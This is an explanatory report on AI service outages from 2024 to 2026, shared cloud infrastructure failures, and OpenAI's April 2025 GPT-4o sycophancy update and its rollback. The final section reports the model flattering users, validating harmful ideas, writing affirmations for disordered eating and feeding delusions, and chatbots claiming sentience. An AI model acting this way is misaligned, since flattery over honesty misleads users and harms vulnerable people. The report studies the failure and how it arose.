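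A power failure at a cloud provider's data centre, not a change at OpenAI, caused an outage on 26 December 2024. OpenAI lost databases there. At the peak, more than 90% of requests to ChatGPT, Sora and several APIs failed, a much higher share than in June 2025, though the text completions API kept working. OpenAI had copies of its databases in other regions, but the cloud provider had to switch over to them by hand. The APIs and Sora recovered by 3:11 pm, about four and a half hours after the failure. OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) gives two times for ChatGPT's full recovery, 6:20 pm in the final account and about 8:16 pm in an earlier notice.

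Switching databases faster would have shortened this failure, but better testing of OpenAI's own changes would not have prevented it. Faster switching would also help if a bad change ever disabled a region.

### The outages of July 2026

OpenAI published causes for at least five outages in July 2026:

| Date | What started it | What failed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | OpenAI changed how it routed web traffic | ChatGPT on the web | 40 minutes |
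| 21 July | An infrastructure provider carried out unintended maintenance on a database | New logins | 22 minutes, then 10 |
| 23 July | An infrastructure provider's maintenance removed network routes | ChatGPT, the API platform, Codex and file features | About 6 hours 40 minutes, in two waves |
| 25 July | OpenAI applied a configuration that did not fit a running service | Login and other functions in ChatGPT, the API platform and Codex | 51 minutes, then 34 |
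| 30 July | OpenAI ran short of capacity | ChatGPT conversations | 87 minutes |

A change or maintenance work started four of the five outages. On 14 July, for example, OpenAI accidentally sent a large share of its web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and recovered within about a minute of reversing the change. OpenAI reported no such trigger for the fifth outage, on 30 July, and said that some conversations had needed more processing than was available.

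In two of the cases, an infrastructure provider that OpenAI depended on made the change. The provider's mistakes also affected OpenAI's customers, who had no contract with the provider.

Three of the outages came in two waves, and automation caused the second wave each time. On 21 July an automatic process restarted the login database again. On 23 July, according to OpenAI, the infrastructure provider's protection against denial-of-service attacks (floods of traffic sent by an attacker) switched on in more regions and blocked legitimate traffic. On 25 July engineers reversed the bad configuration in under an hour and tried to block it. But a bug made the block fail, and an automatic deployment restored the configuration, according to OpenAI.

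Incident reports show only the failures of such automation, because a restart that fixes a database within seconds never appears in one. These cases therefore don't show that the automation does more harm than good. But they suggest that engineers should check what their automatic systems will do next before they treat an outage as over.

The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI merged ChatGPT, Codex and its API into a single platform in May, two months before these outages. The merger could have given the products more parts in common, but it cannot explain all of the shared failures, because the April login trouble had already affected Codex.

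### Outages from October to December 2026

Large outages continued in the autumn. On 21 October, OpenAI listed 33 components as degraded at once, including login, voice, image generation and the API, and applied a first remedy about a minute later, according to Pingoru's *Degraded performance in ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs* (2026). On 11 November, OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting logins, sign-ups, and ChatGPT features* (2026) reported those errors as well as errors when developers' programs created conversations through the API.

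Anthropic's chat app, API and coding agent all had problems on 13 November, according to the company's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, the Claude API, and Claude Code* (2026). The same products failed again ten days later. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists five affected current models, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, and reports errors in others. The company found the cause within about eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes after that, but the service did not look normal for another hour, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

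Two days later, on 25 November, ChatGPT and Codex had errors for four hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). OpenAI confirmed a limited disruption of ChatGPT on 1 December, Schenck (2026) reported in *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening*.

None of these notices gives a cause. When many models or products fail at once, the fault is most likely in a part they share, as with the 33 components in October. But a bad change, a power failure and a shortage of capacity can all produce the same list of errors, so it is too early to count these outages as further examples of internal changes.

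### How often providers fail

Both companies publish uptime, the share of time for which they count a service as working. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the figures for the 90 days to early September 2026. The hours here follow from the percentages:

| Service | Uptime over 90 days | Equivalent downtime |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | About 8 hours |
| OpenAI's APIs | 99.94% | About 1 hour 20 minutes |
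| Claude's chat app | 99.4% | About 13 hours |
| Claude's API | 99.5% | About 11 hours |

Claude's API had been less reliable in the spring. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts its availability at about 99.05% for the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption, and calls this substandard for business use.

If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example all ran on an API with 99.5% uptime, and every outage were complete, they would all be down together for about 11 hours a quarter. But most outages are partial, which uptime percentages don't show. In one set of figures from OpenAI, ChatGPT as a whole had 99.26% uptime, lower than any of its 16 components. Conversations, the component most people use, had 99.95%. The overall figure can't be an average, since it is lower than every component's. The components' separate downtimes add up to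 about 0.8%, close to the 0.74% for the whole, so OpenAI seems to count ChatGPT as down when any one component is down. If so, only part of ChatGPT was failing for most of its eight hours of downtime, and many users would have noticed nothing.

Incident counts vary even more. The Next Web found roughly 166 on OpenAI's status page over about nine months, or 18 a month, and Notebookcheck found 36 in July 2026. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies on user reports, recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the year to 3 September 2026, totaling about 22.5 hours. OpenAI's status page covers all its products and includes faults few people would notice, such as delayed cost data in a tool for business customers.

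The most widely quoted evidence that AI outages are increasing comes from Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects complaints from users. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* summarises the company's analysis of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Ookla classed a day as high-disruption for a service if US users filed more than ten times that service's median daily number of reports. It counted six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

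Complaints also rise when more people use a service, even if it fails no more often than before. Suppose a service normally gets 100 reports a day, so its threshold is 1,000, and a small outage brings 400. If the number of users triples, the same outage brings 1,200 reports and crosses the threshold. Comparing a service with its own median corrects for this only if the median keeps up with the growth. Claude was growing very quickly, and its average daily reports were three times as high in March 2026 as in February.

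The reports also reflect people's habits. Complaints about Copilot, which many people use at work, cluster on weekdays. Users also blame the wrong service. On 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of one another, Downdetector received about 500 reports about Gemini, although Google had posted no outage for it.

Growth can also cause real outages if a provider cannot add servers fast enough. Ookla attributes much of Claude's trouble to its rapid expansion, and Anthropic's own figure of about 20 hours of disruption in the 90 days to late April supports the view that Claude was unreliable that spring. But the rise from six days to 51 probably overstates how much less reliable AI services became, because they had many more users to report problems.

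## Shared infrastructure beneath competing model providers

Two of OpenAI's outages in July 2026 began at infrastructure providers, which usually have many customers. If two competing AI companies buy from the same infrastructure provider, a single fault can take both down. A business that pays for both in case one fails may then lose access to both.

### What rival services can share

The most basic thing competing model providers can share is a data centre, the building that houses their machines. Everything inside depends on the same power supply, cooling and network lines, so a power failure can stop every company's machines.

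Cloud companies group nearby data centres into regions and run each region with shared software. A fault in that software can take several data centres offline at once, even if each has its own power supply. Customers can spread their systems across several regions, but many keep something essential, such as an account database, in only one.

Competing model providers may also use the same delivery network. Many large websites receive their visitors through a company such as Cloudflare, which takes each request at a server near the user, filters out attacks and passes the rest on. If that company fails, users see errors even though the models are working. The routes between networks can fail too. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes a 2019 incident in which the US carrier Verizon accepted incorrect routes from a small network and passed them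 on, which sent large volumes of traffic down an unsuitable path.

Login services are a dependency that is easier to overlook. People may sign in to an AI service through a Google account or their employer's identity system, and the AI company may keep its own identity records in a rented cloud. On 19 July 2026, cloud maintenance cut off a regional copy of a database behind one of OpenAI's internal identity services. OpenAI reported that, for up to 57 minutes, some people could not load or continue ChatGPT conversations and some Codex requests failed.

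A fault at a shared supplier may affect only some of its customers, because they may use different regions or have prepared differently. In February 2017 an operator at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, entered a wrong value and removed too many servers from its S3 storage service. Many customers' applications failed for hours, but Netflix stayed up because it had designed its systems to tolerate the loss of a component.

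### Three cloud failures in 2025

Google Cloud's failure on 12 June 2025 had much in common with the CrowdStrike crash. Google's Service Control system checks whether each API request is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, engineers added code for a new kind of quota check, which they released region by region. The faulty part would run only when someone created a quota policy that used it, and nobody did so during the release, so the gradual rollout never tested it.

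On 12 June Google updated a quota policy and left some fields blank by mistake. The update reached every region within seconds because Google manages quotas globally. When Service Control read the blank fields, it tried to use data that was not there and crashed. It then restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within about 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in one large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database holding the policies. Many Google APIs returned errors for about three hours in all.

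The failure also spread to Cloudflare, which has its own worldwide network. Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare products use, relied on another company's storage, which failed along with Google Cloud. Cloudflare's main delivery network stayed up, but several services were impaired for two hours and 28 minutes, according to Tauschek. They included Workers AI, which runs AI models for developers, and Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications. A developer who used Workers AI as a backup for a model on Google Cloud could have lost both. OpenAI's models kept running that day, but some users had trouble signing in through outside login services.

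The AWS failure of 20 October 2025 began in us-east-1, the company's Northern Virginia region, with the DNS records for the database service DynamoDB. AWS updates these records automatically, and no person had made a change to set off the failure. One program writes plans listing the current addresses, and several worker processes apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one process fails.

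That night one worker was unusually slow. While it was still applying an old plan, a second worker applied a newer one and started to delete outdated plans. The slow worker then replaced the newer plan with its old one, and the second worker deleted that old plan. This left DynamoDB's regional address record empty. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process finishes first. The automation could not repair the empty record, so people had to do it by hand.

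Programs could find the DynamoDB database again in under three hours, but AWS needed more than 14 to recover fully. Its system for starting virtual machines depended on DynamoDB and had built up a backlog. Then the system that spreads traffic across machines began removing healthy ones because health checks were unreliable. Tauschek lists ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat among the services disrupted. The AI search engine Perplexity also went down.

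Rival chatbots lost service on 18 November 2025 because they relied on Cloudflare, whose network failed. Cloudflare estimates whether visitors are people or bots using a file of characteristics that it rebuilds every few minutes and sends to its whole network. That morning, its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries and doubled the file's size. The file then exceeded a limit in the software that handles traffic, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

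Cloudflare's engineers had been changing the database gradually, so at first some rebuilds used the changed part and produced bad files, while others produced good ones. As bad and good files alternated, the network failed, recovered and failed again, which initially led the engineers to suspect an attack. The main disruption lasted just over three hours, and full recovery took almost six. The outage affected both ChatGPT and Claude, although nothing was wrong with either company's models.

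| Failure | What started it | Flaw already present | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June | Google updated a quota policy | Code that could not handle blank fields | Cloudflare's Workers AI; some OpenAI logins |
| AWS, 20 October | Two automatic processes collided | A race condition in DNS updates | ChatGPT; Perplexity |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | Cloudflare changed database permissions | Software that crashed on an oversized file | ChatGPT; Claude |

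Google and Cloudflare each made a deliberate change that exposed an existing flaw. At AWS, unlucky timing alone triggered a flaw in the automation. An engineer who watches a change closely may connect it with the errors that follow, but at AWS there was no new change to watch or reverse.

In the Google and Cloudflare failures, automatic copying spread bad data around the world. Google rolled out its code gradually, and Cloudflare did the same with its database change, but both companies sent the data everywhere at once. Cloudflare's many locations offered little protection because they all received the same file.

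### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half of one another. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026), written while the services were still failing, noted that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Times in the table are in Pacific time.

| Service | Began | Ended | Cause given by the company |
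|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at a Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | About 7:43 am | Fix at 8:17 am, incident closed at 9:55 am | A routing error |

Anthropic said at 6:41 that it had identified the cause, 15 minutes after its first public notice, but it did not announce a fix until 9:06. The fault affected its website, API and coding agent. The affected models included Opus 5 and several versions of Mythos and Fable, but by 8:25 only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had problems. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are down* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku seemed to be working during the outage. Users saw error 529, "Overloaded", which can mean either that a service has lost servers or that it has too many requests.

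Grok comes from SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, formerly called xAI. Its outage was the longest of the three, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. SpaceXAI's *Service Status* page listed Grok's apps and both US regions of its API as down, but the European API, the login service and the company website as available. That pattern fits a loss of computing capacity in the United States much better than a fault in logins or in a worldwide delivery network.

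SpaceXAI later apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners". It did not name the partners or explain what had gone wrong. Musk said the company was taking action to prevent a repeat, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

ChatGPT was the last to fail, and an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable for some users. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reports that people trying to reach the website got 404 ("page not found") errors. This supports OpenAI's explanation, since an overloaded service more often responds slowly, times out or tells users to try later.

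The status pages of Microsoft's cloud, AWS and Cloudflare showed no large outage when Ars Technica checked them, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, although many people had first suspected a supplier common to all three chatbots. This is good evidence against a repeat of Cloudflare's November 2025 failure, because another failure of that size would also have broken thousands of unrelated websites. It is weaker evidence against a fault that affected only a few customers, which a supplier might never post on a public page.

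Some reports counted Google's Gemini as a fourth failure, on thin evidence. The complaints on Downdetector may have been meant for other services. The main other sign was a rise in failed API requests, which outside monitoring found between about 7:45 and 8:15, almost exactly the period of ChatGPT's routing error. Google never confirmed a problem, and Notebookcheck found that the Gemini models seemed unaffected. People who had lost ChatGPT may have moved to Gemini and briefly slowed it down, or Gemini may have had a short, mild problem of its own.

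### Anthropic's lease in Memphis

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent "all of the compute capacity" at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that SpaceX had struggled to make the site work with its other data centres because of mismatched chips and delays in the connections between them.

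Claude runs partly on machines in a competitor's data centre in Memphis, the city where Grok's outage began, and the two services failed within about seven minutes of each other. Claude's outage also matches what would have happened if Anthropic had suddenly lost those machines. The remaining servers would have received more requests than they could handle and returned "Overloaded" errors. The models that depended most on Memphis would have had problems while others kept working. Engineers would have noticed the missing data centre quickly but needed time to move the work elsewhere.

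SpaceXAI's apology adds to the case because it means at least one outside customer was affected. Anthropic is the most likely one, but there are other possibilities. By November SpaceX was also renting capacity to Google, and the two leases together brought in more than half of its revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. If Google was already using the capacity in September, Gemini's half-hour of trouble might also be linked to Memphis, but its timing fits ChatGPT's failure much better.

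The lease also complicates this explanation. If Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, Grok should not be running there. SpaceX has a newer site in the Memphis area, Colossus 2, but a fault at only one site would not normally stop both services. A common cause would have to be something the sites share, such as a power supply, network connection or management software, unless part of Grok still depends on Colossus 1. SpaceXAI referred only to "our Memphis compute center", which could mean either site or both.

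Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED, and its phrase "infrastructure issue" could describe either a failed data centre in Memphis or a mistake in its own network. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has publicly connected the two outages. A shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages is unconfirmed but more likely than not.

### Coincidence, a shared facility or overload

The Claude and Grok outages are unlikely to have coincided by chance. Claude often fails for reasons unrelated to Memphis, and Notebookcheck (2026) noted that several of its models had returned errors at the same time in late August. But even if Claude had a long outage every week, the chance that one would start within seven minutes of Grok's would be only about 1 in 700.

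Coincidence is a much better explanation for the ChatGPT failure, which came 80 minutes after Claude's. OpenAI had posted 36 incidents in July alone, so a fault somewhere in its products during any given three-hour period is not surprising, though faults this large are rarer. OpenAI had also made a routing mistake on 14 July, when no rival was having problems.

A similar overlap occurred in June 2024, before Anthropic rented anything in Memphis. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had problems on the same morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). ChatGPT was down for almost three hours, and the other two recovered sooner. Tech Newsday suspected a wider internet problem then too, but the overlap alone could not establish one.

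A shared facility can explain the Claude and Grok outages but probably not ChatGPT's. None of the reports connects OpenAI with the Memphis site, and a data centre failure there would be unlikely to cause 404 errors at OpenAI more than an hour later.

The remaining possibility is that users of the failed services overloaded another. Some people on X suggested that Claude's and Grok's users had rushed to ChatGPT, according to ITPro. Software can also shift the load, because some companies use programs that automatically send requests to a second AI provider when the first fails. Tauschek adds that repeated retries could increase the load. This would be a cascade rather than a common cause, such as a failed data centre in Memphis.

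Users switching from ChatGPT cannot have brought down Claude or Grok, because both failed first. Users switching from Grok are unlikely to have brought down Claude, because Claude's errors began slightly before the reported start of Grok's outage. That leaves ChatGPT as the service that could have been brought down this way. The 80-minute delay is too long for automatic switching, which would take seconds or minutes. It fits better with people switching by hand, who might have given up on Claude gradually as the working day began on the West Coast.

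OpenAI's explanation is evidence against a simple overload but doesn't rule out an indirect one. Although there is no evidence that this happened, an engineer or an automatic system might have responded to a sharp rise in traffic by redirecting some of it incorrectly, which OpenAI could accurately call a routing error.

Most likely, one cause in Memphis affected both Claude and Grok, and OpenAI had a separate fault. There is good circumstantial evidence for the shared cause. The evidence for a separate fault is mainly OpenAI's statement and the type of error, and extra traffic from the other two services may have contributed to that fault.

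### Why customers can't find out

Internal records at Anthropic and SpaceXAI would settle most of this. Anthropic knows which machines were running Opus 5 that morning and when they stopped responding. If a large group in Memphis stopped responding at 6:23, Claude's outage began there. SpaceXAI knows which partners it was apologising to, and whether power, cooling, networking or software failed.

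Comparing the number of requests OpenAI received each minute between 6:23 and 7:43 with the same period on an ordinary Thursday would help test whether overload caused the ChatGPT outage. Normal traffic would rule overload out, while a sharp rise would make it plausible. In that case, OpenAI's log of routing changes would show whether the error was a response to the extra traffic. Coincidence would become the best explanation if each company identified a separate event that was enough to cause its outage.

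Customers have no access to these records. Model providers compete and have little reason to reveal how much capacity they rent, where they run each model or how close they are to their limits. Supply contracts are usually confidential, and a detailed map of suppliers would help an attacker. A provider that blames its infrastructure supplier may damage a relationship it needs, particularly when it cannot quickly replace the supplier's machines. Regulators can sometimes demand such information about critical suppliers, but ordinary business customers cannot.

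Providers publish some explanations voluntarily. OpenAI later marked its 3 September incident as having a published write-up. But even a detailed write-up can omit what a customer needs to compare two providers. In its report on the 23 July outage, OpenAI explained how its infrastructure provider's maintenance had spread to network devices it should not have touched, and described plans to distribute more services across several regions. OpenAI did not name the infrastructure provider, so a customer who kept Claude as a backup could not tell whether Anthropic relied on the same company.

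Some layers of shared infrastructure are easier to see from outside than others. Anyone can look up which content delivery network a website uses, because its network addresses are public. But customers can't tell from a model's answer which data center produced it, and the provider can move the model to another one the next day without telling anybody. A customer's check of every supplier could therefore be out of date within a month.

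Public timestamps are also too imprecise to show the order of failures that begin minutes apart. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI posted its first notice on 3 September at 7:58, 15 minutes after the routing error began. A fault can also disable the tools a supplier uses to post notices. During the 2017 S3 failure, AWS could not update its status dashboard normally because the update tool depended on S3.

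Customers can time outages more precisely by sending a small test request to each provider every minute. They can also test the same model through different suppliers, since Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own clouds. If those versions kept working on 3 September while Anthropic's own API failed, the fault was probably in Anthropic's capacity or network, not in the model. That would narrow the search but not identify the building where the fault occurred.

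## The ChatGPT sycophancy update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which gave much more flattering and agreeable answers. Test requests that detect outages would probably have shown nothing wrong, because the service kept answering. OpenAI began to withdraw the new version three days later.

AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model gives answers that please users even when the answers are false or bad for them. When one person described a plan to sell excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and "genius" in a reply that Willison (2025) reproduces. The user reported that it had also advised spending $30,000 on the plan. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when someone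 pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

People tend to post the most absurd replies they get, so these examples don't show how often ChatGPT behaved this way. But OpenAI confirmed that the whole model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model praised users too much and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

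### How OpenAI trained the update

To make an update like this, OpenAI starts with a base model trained to predict text. It fine-tunes this model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The score combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Changing the weights changes what the model learns.

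The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they find out whether its advice was good, and praise is pleasant immediately. OpenAI believes the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

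An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless. Suppose someone shows the model a weak business plan, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one. The primary signal gives the frank reply 8 points and the flattering one 5. Signals based on what users like give the frank reply 4 and the flattering one 9. Engineers are considering two changes, each moving a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to the signals based on what users like.

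| Invented training recipe | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 8.0 | 5.0 | Frank |
| With either change alone | 7.2 | 5.8 | Frank |
| With both changes | 6.4 | 6.6 | Flattering |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see the frank reply score higher both times. With both changes together, the flattering reply scores only 0.2 points higher, but that can be enough to make the model more flattering, because training reinforces this small preference over many prompts.

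OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them into one model. The April version combined changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the training data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI suspects that together they made the model more sycophantic. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

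OpenAI called this an early assessment. It fits what Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They write that OpenAI's teams analyzed the new version and concluded that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. It is less clear how new the ratings were. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The April change may therefore have been in how it used the ratings, or how much they counted.

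### How the update passed review

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. These scores came from offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions run without users. The evaluations covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users trying to cause harm.

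None of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. A sycophantic model can still solve maths problems correctly and refuse to help with crimes, so good results on those tests were little evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which small groups of users try different versions. The version that employees called HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on such ratings, so the model could be expected to do well.

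The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before launch in what the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought this model felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clearly staff identified the problem. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

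OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and its testers' subjective misgivings, and it launched the update because trial users had liked it. A week later it wrote that "this was the wrong call" and that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements. The mistake is understandable if the testers felt only a vague unease, but harder to excuse if the team had already identified the problem.

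The risk was also well known. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues had found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

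### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The entry for that Friday in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions better use of memory, better problem-solving in science and maths, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". A careful reader could learn that the model had changed but not that it would flatter them more, so for practical purposes the change was silent.

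Users noticed the sycophancy anyway. By Saturday Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattering excessively, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). OpenAI monitored feedback and usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, which is quick because nobody has to retrain or replace the model. Willison thinks OpenAI deleted the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", though the company had not confirmed this. But according to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argues that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is part of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no instruction can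 simply switch it off.

OpenAI said the new prompt removed much of the harm, but it still began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Free users had the older version back by Tuesday morning, and paying users were due to get it later that day.

Some people therefore had the faulty version for up to five days. CrowdStrike withdrew its file after 78 minutes, but crashing computers are much easier to notice than a change in tone. OpenAI's staff had to decide whether a wave of complaints meant the model was bad or only different, while many other users seemed to like it, as Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* notes. The rollback could not reverse the effects of advice people had already followed.

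### Who received the update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. Users could not keep the old version or postpone the new one, as one participant in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* explained to another who had asked for that choice. Anyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT after that Friday, including employees who used it for work, was therefore likely to get the new version.

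The ChatGPT update did not change every product built on GPT-4o. OpenAI's API offered several versions of the model under different names. Some names referred to dated snapshots, which OpenAI promises not to update, while others were aliases, which it can point to a newer version.

| Name in the API | What it pointed to | April update? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and other dated snapshots | One fixed version | No |
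| gpt-4o | The snapshot of 6 August 2024 | No |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | The GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT | Probably not |

The name most developers would choose, gpt-4o, pointed to a version more than eight months old, according to a reply in the forum thread *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The reply mentioned plans for a new dated version in 2025, but OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no new snapshot of the standard GPT-4o text model between November 2024 and the rollback.

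It is uncertain whether chatgpt-4o-latest received the update. OpenAI created this alias in August 2024 to follow whatever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using, so it should have received the update eventually. The Decoder wrote on 26 April that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported on launch day that developers could not yet use the new version through the API.

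OpenAI's release notes support Neowin's account. The March note said the new version was available in the API as chatgpt-4o-latest, but the April note doesn't mention the API. The Changelog also shows no April update to the alias, but this is weak evidence because it omits the March update too. OpenAI most likely withdrew the April update before moving the alias to it. A developer who used the alias that weekend could check whether it changed by comparing saved answers from before and after the update.

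Even if the alias changed, the change probably affected few business products. OpenAI recommends other models for most API integrations and offers this one mainly for testing its latest chat improvements.

But developers who used the alias did get the March version, as Willison (2025) reported at the time in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*. The March version was also sycophantic.

### What the rollback left in place

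OpenAI described the restored model only as an earlier version with more balanced responses. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding, and a rollback could not remove the sycophancy without also removing those gains.

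This makes it hard to say how much harm the April update did. Transformer describes replies that egged on people who seemed to be having psychotic episodes and encouraged someone to emotionally abuse a partner. These replies show what the model would write, but not what happened to anyone afterwards.

The most serious evidence covers a much longer period than the few days HH was in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Altman had already received strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them, and other users were in trouble through the spring and summer.

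The cases also have no comparison group. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some would have had a crisis while using it even if it had never flattered anyone. OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Many vulnerable people were therefore talking to one model, but the figure doesn't show how many of them it made worse. Journalists can also miss cases, so the count of 50 may be far too low.

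*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Many of the participants came from a support group and others from news stories, so the study can show how a spiral develops but not how common it is.

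Sycophantic models plausibly made some of these crises worse. The April version probably accounts for a small part of the harm, because few of the conversations could have taken place while it was running.

### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as a less sycophantic replacement for GPT-4o. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues compared the two models that autumn. They had another AI model play a user with conspiratorial, manic or pseudo-scientific ideas. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each model in ChatGPT itself, and the researchers then repeated the conversations through the API. Two research assistants marked every instance of sycophancy and seven other behaviours, and scored each from 1 to 3 for strength.

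GPT-4o was still quite sycophantic in ChatGPT months after the rollback, averaging 1.66 points of sycophancy per turn. GPT-5 was clearly better, averaging 0.78. The score for reinforcing delusions fell further, from 3.57 for GPT-4o to 1.06 for GPT-5.

Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's score of 0.78 as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This slightly overstates the problem, because a strong instance counts for up to three points, so the number of instances per turn could be well below 0.78. The two assistants also often disagreed about what counted as sycophancy, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.21. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so the results don't apply to simple requests, such as asking for a recipe. The study did not include HH, so it can't show how much the rollback helped.

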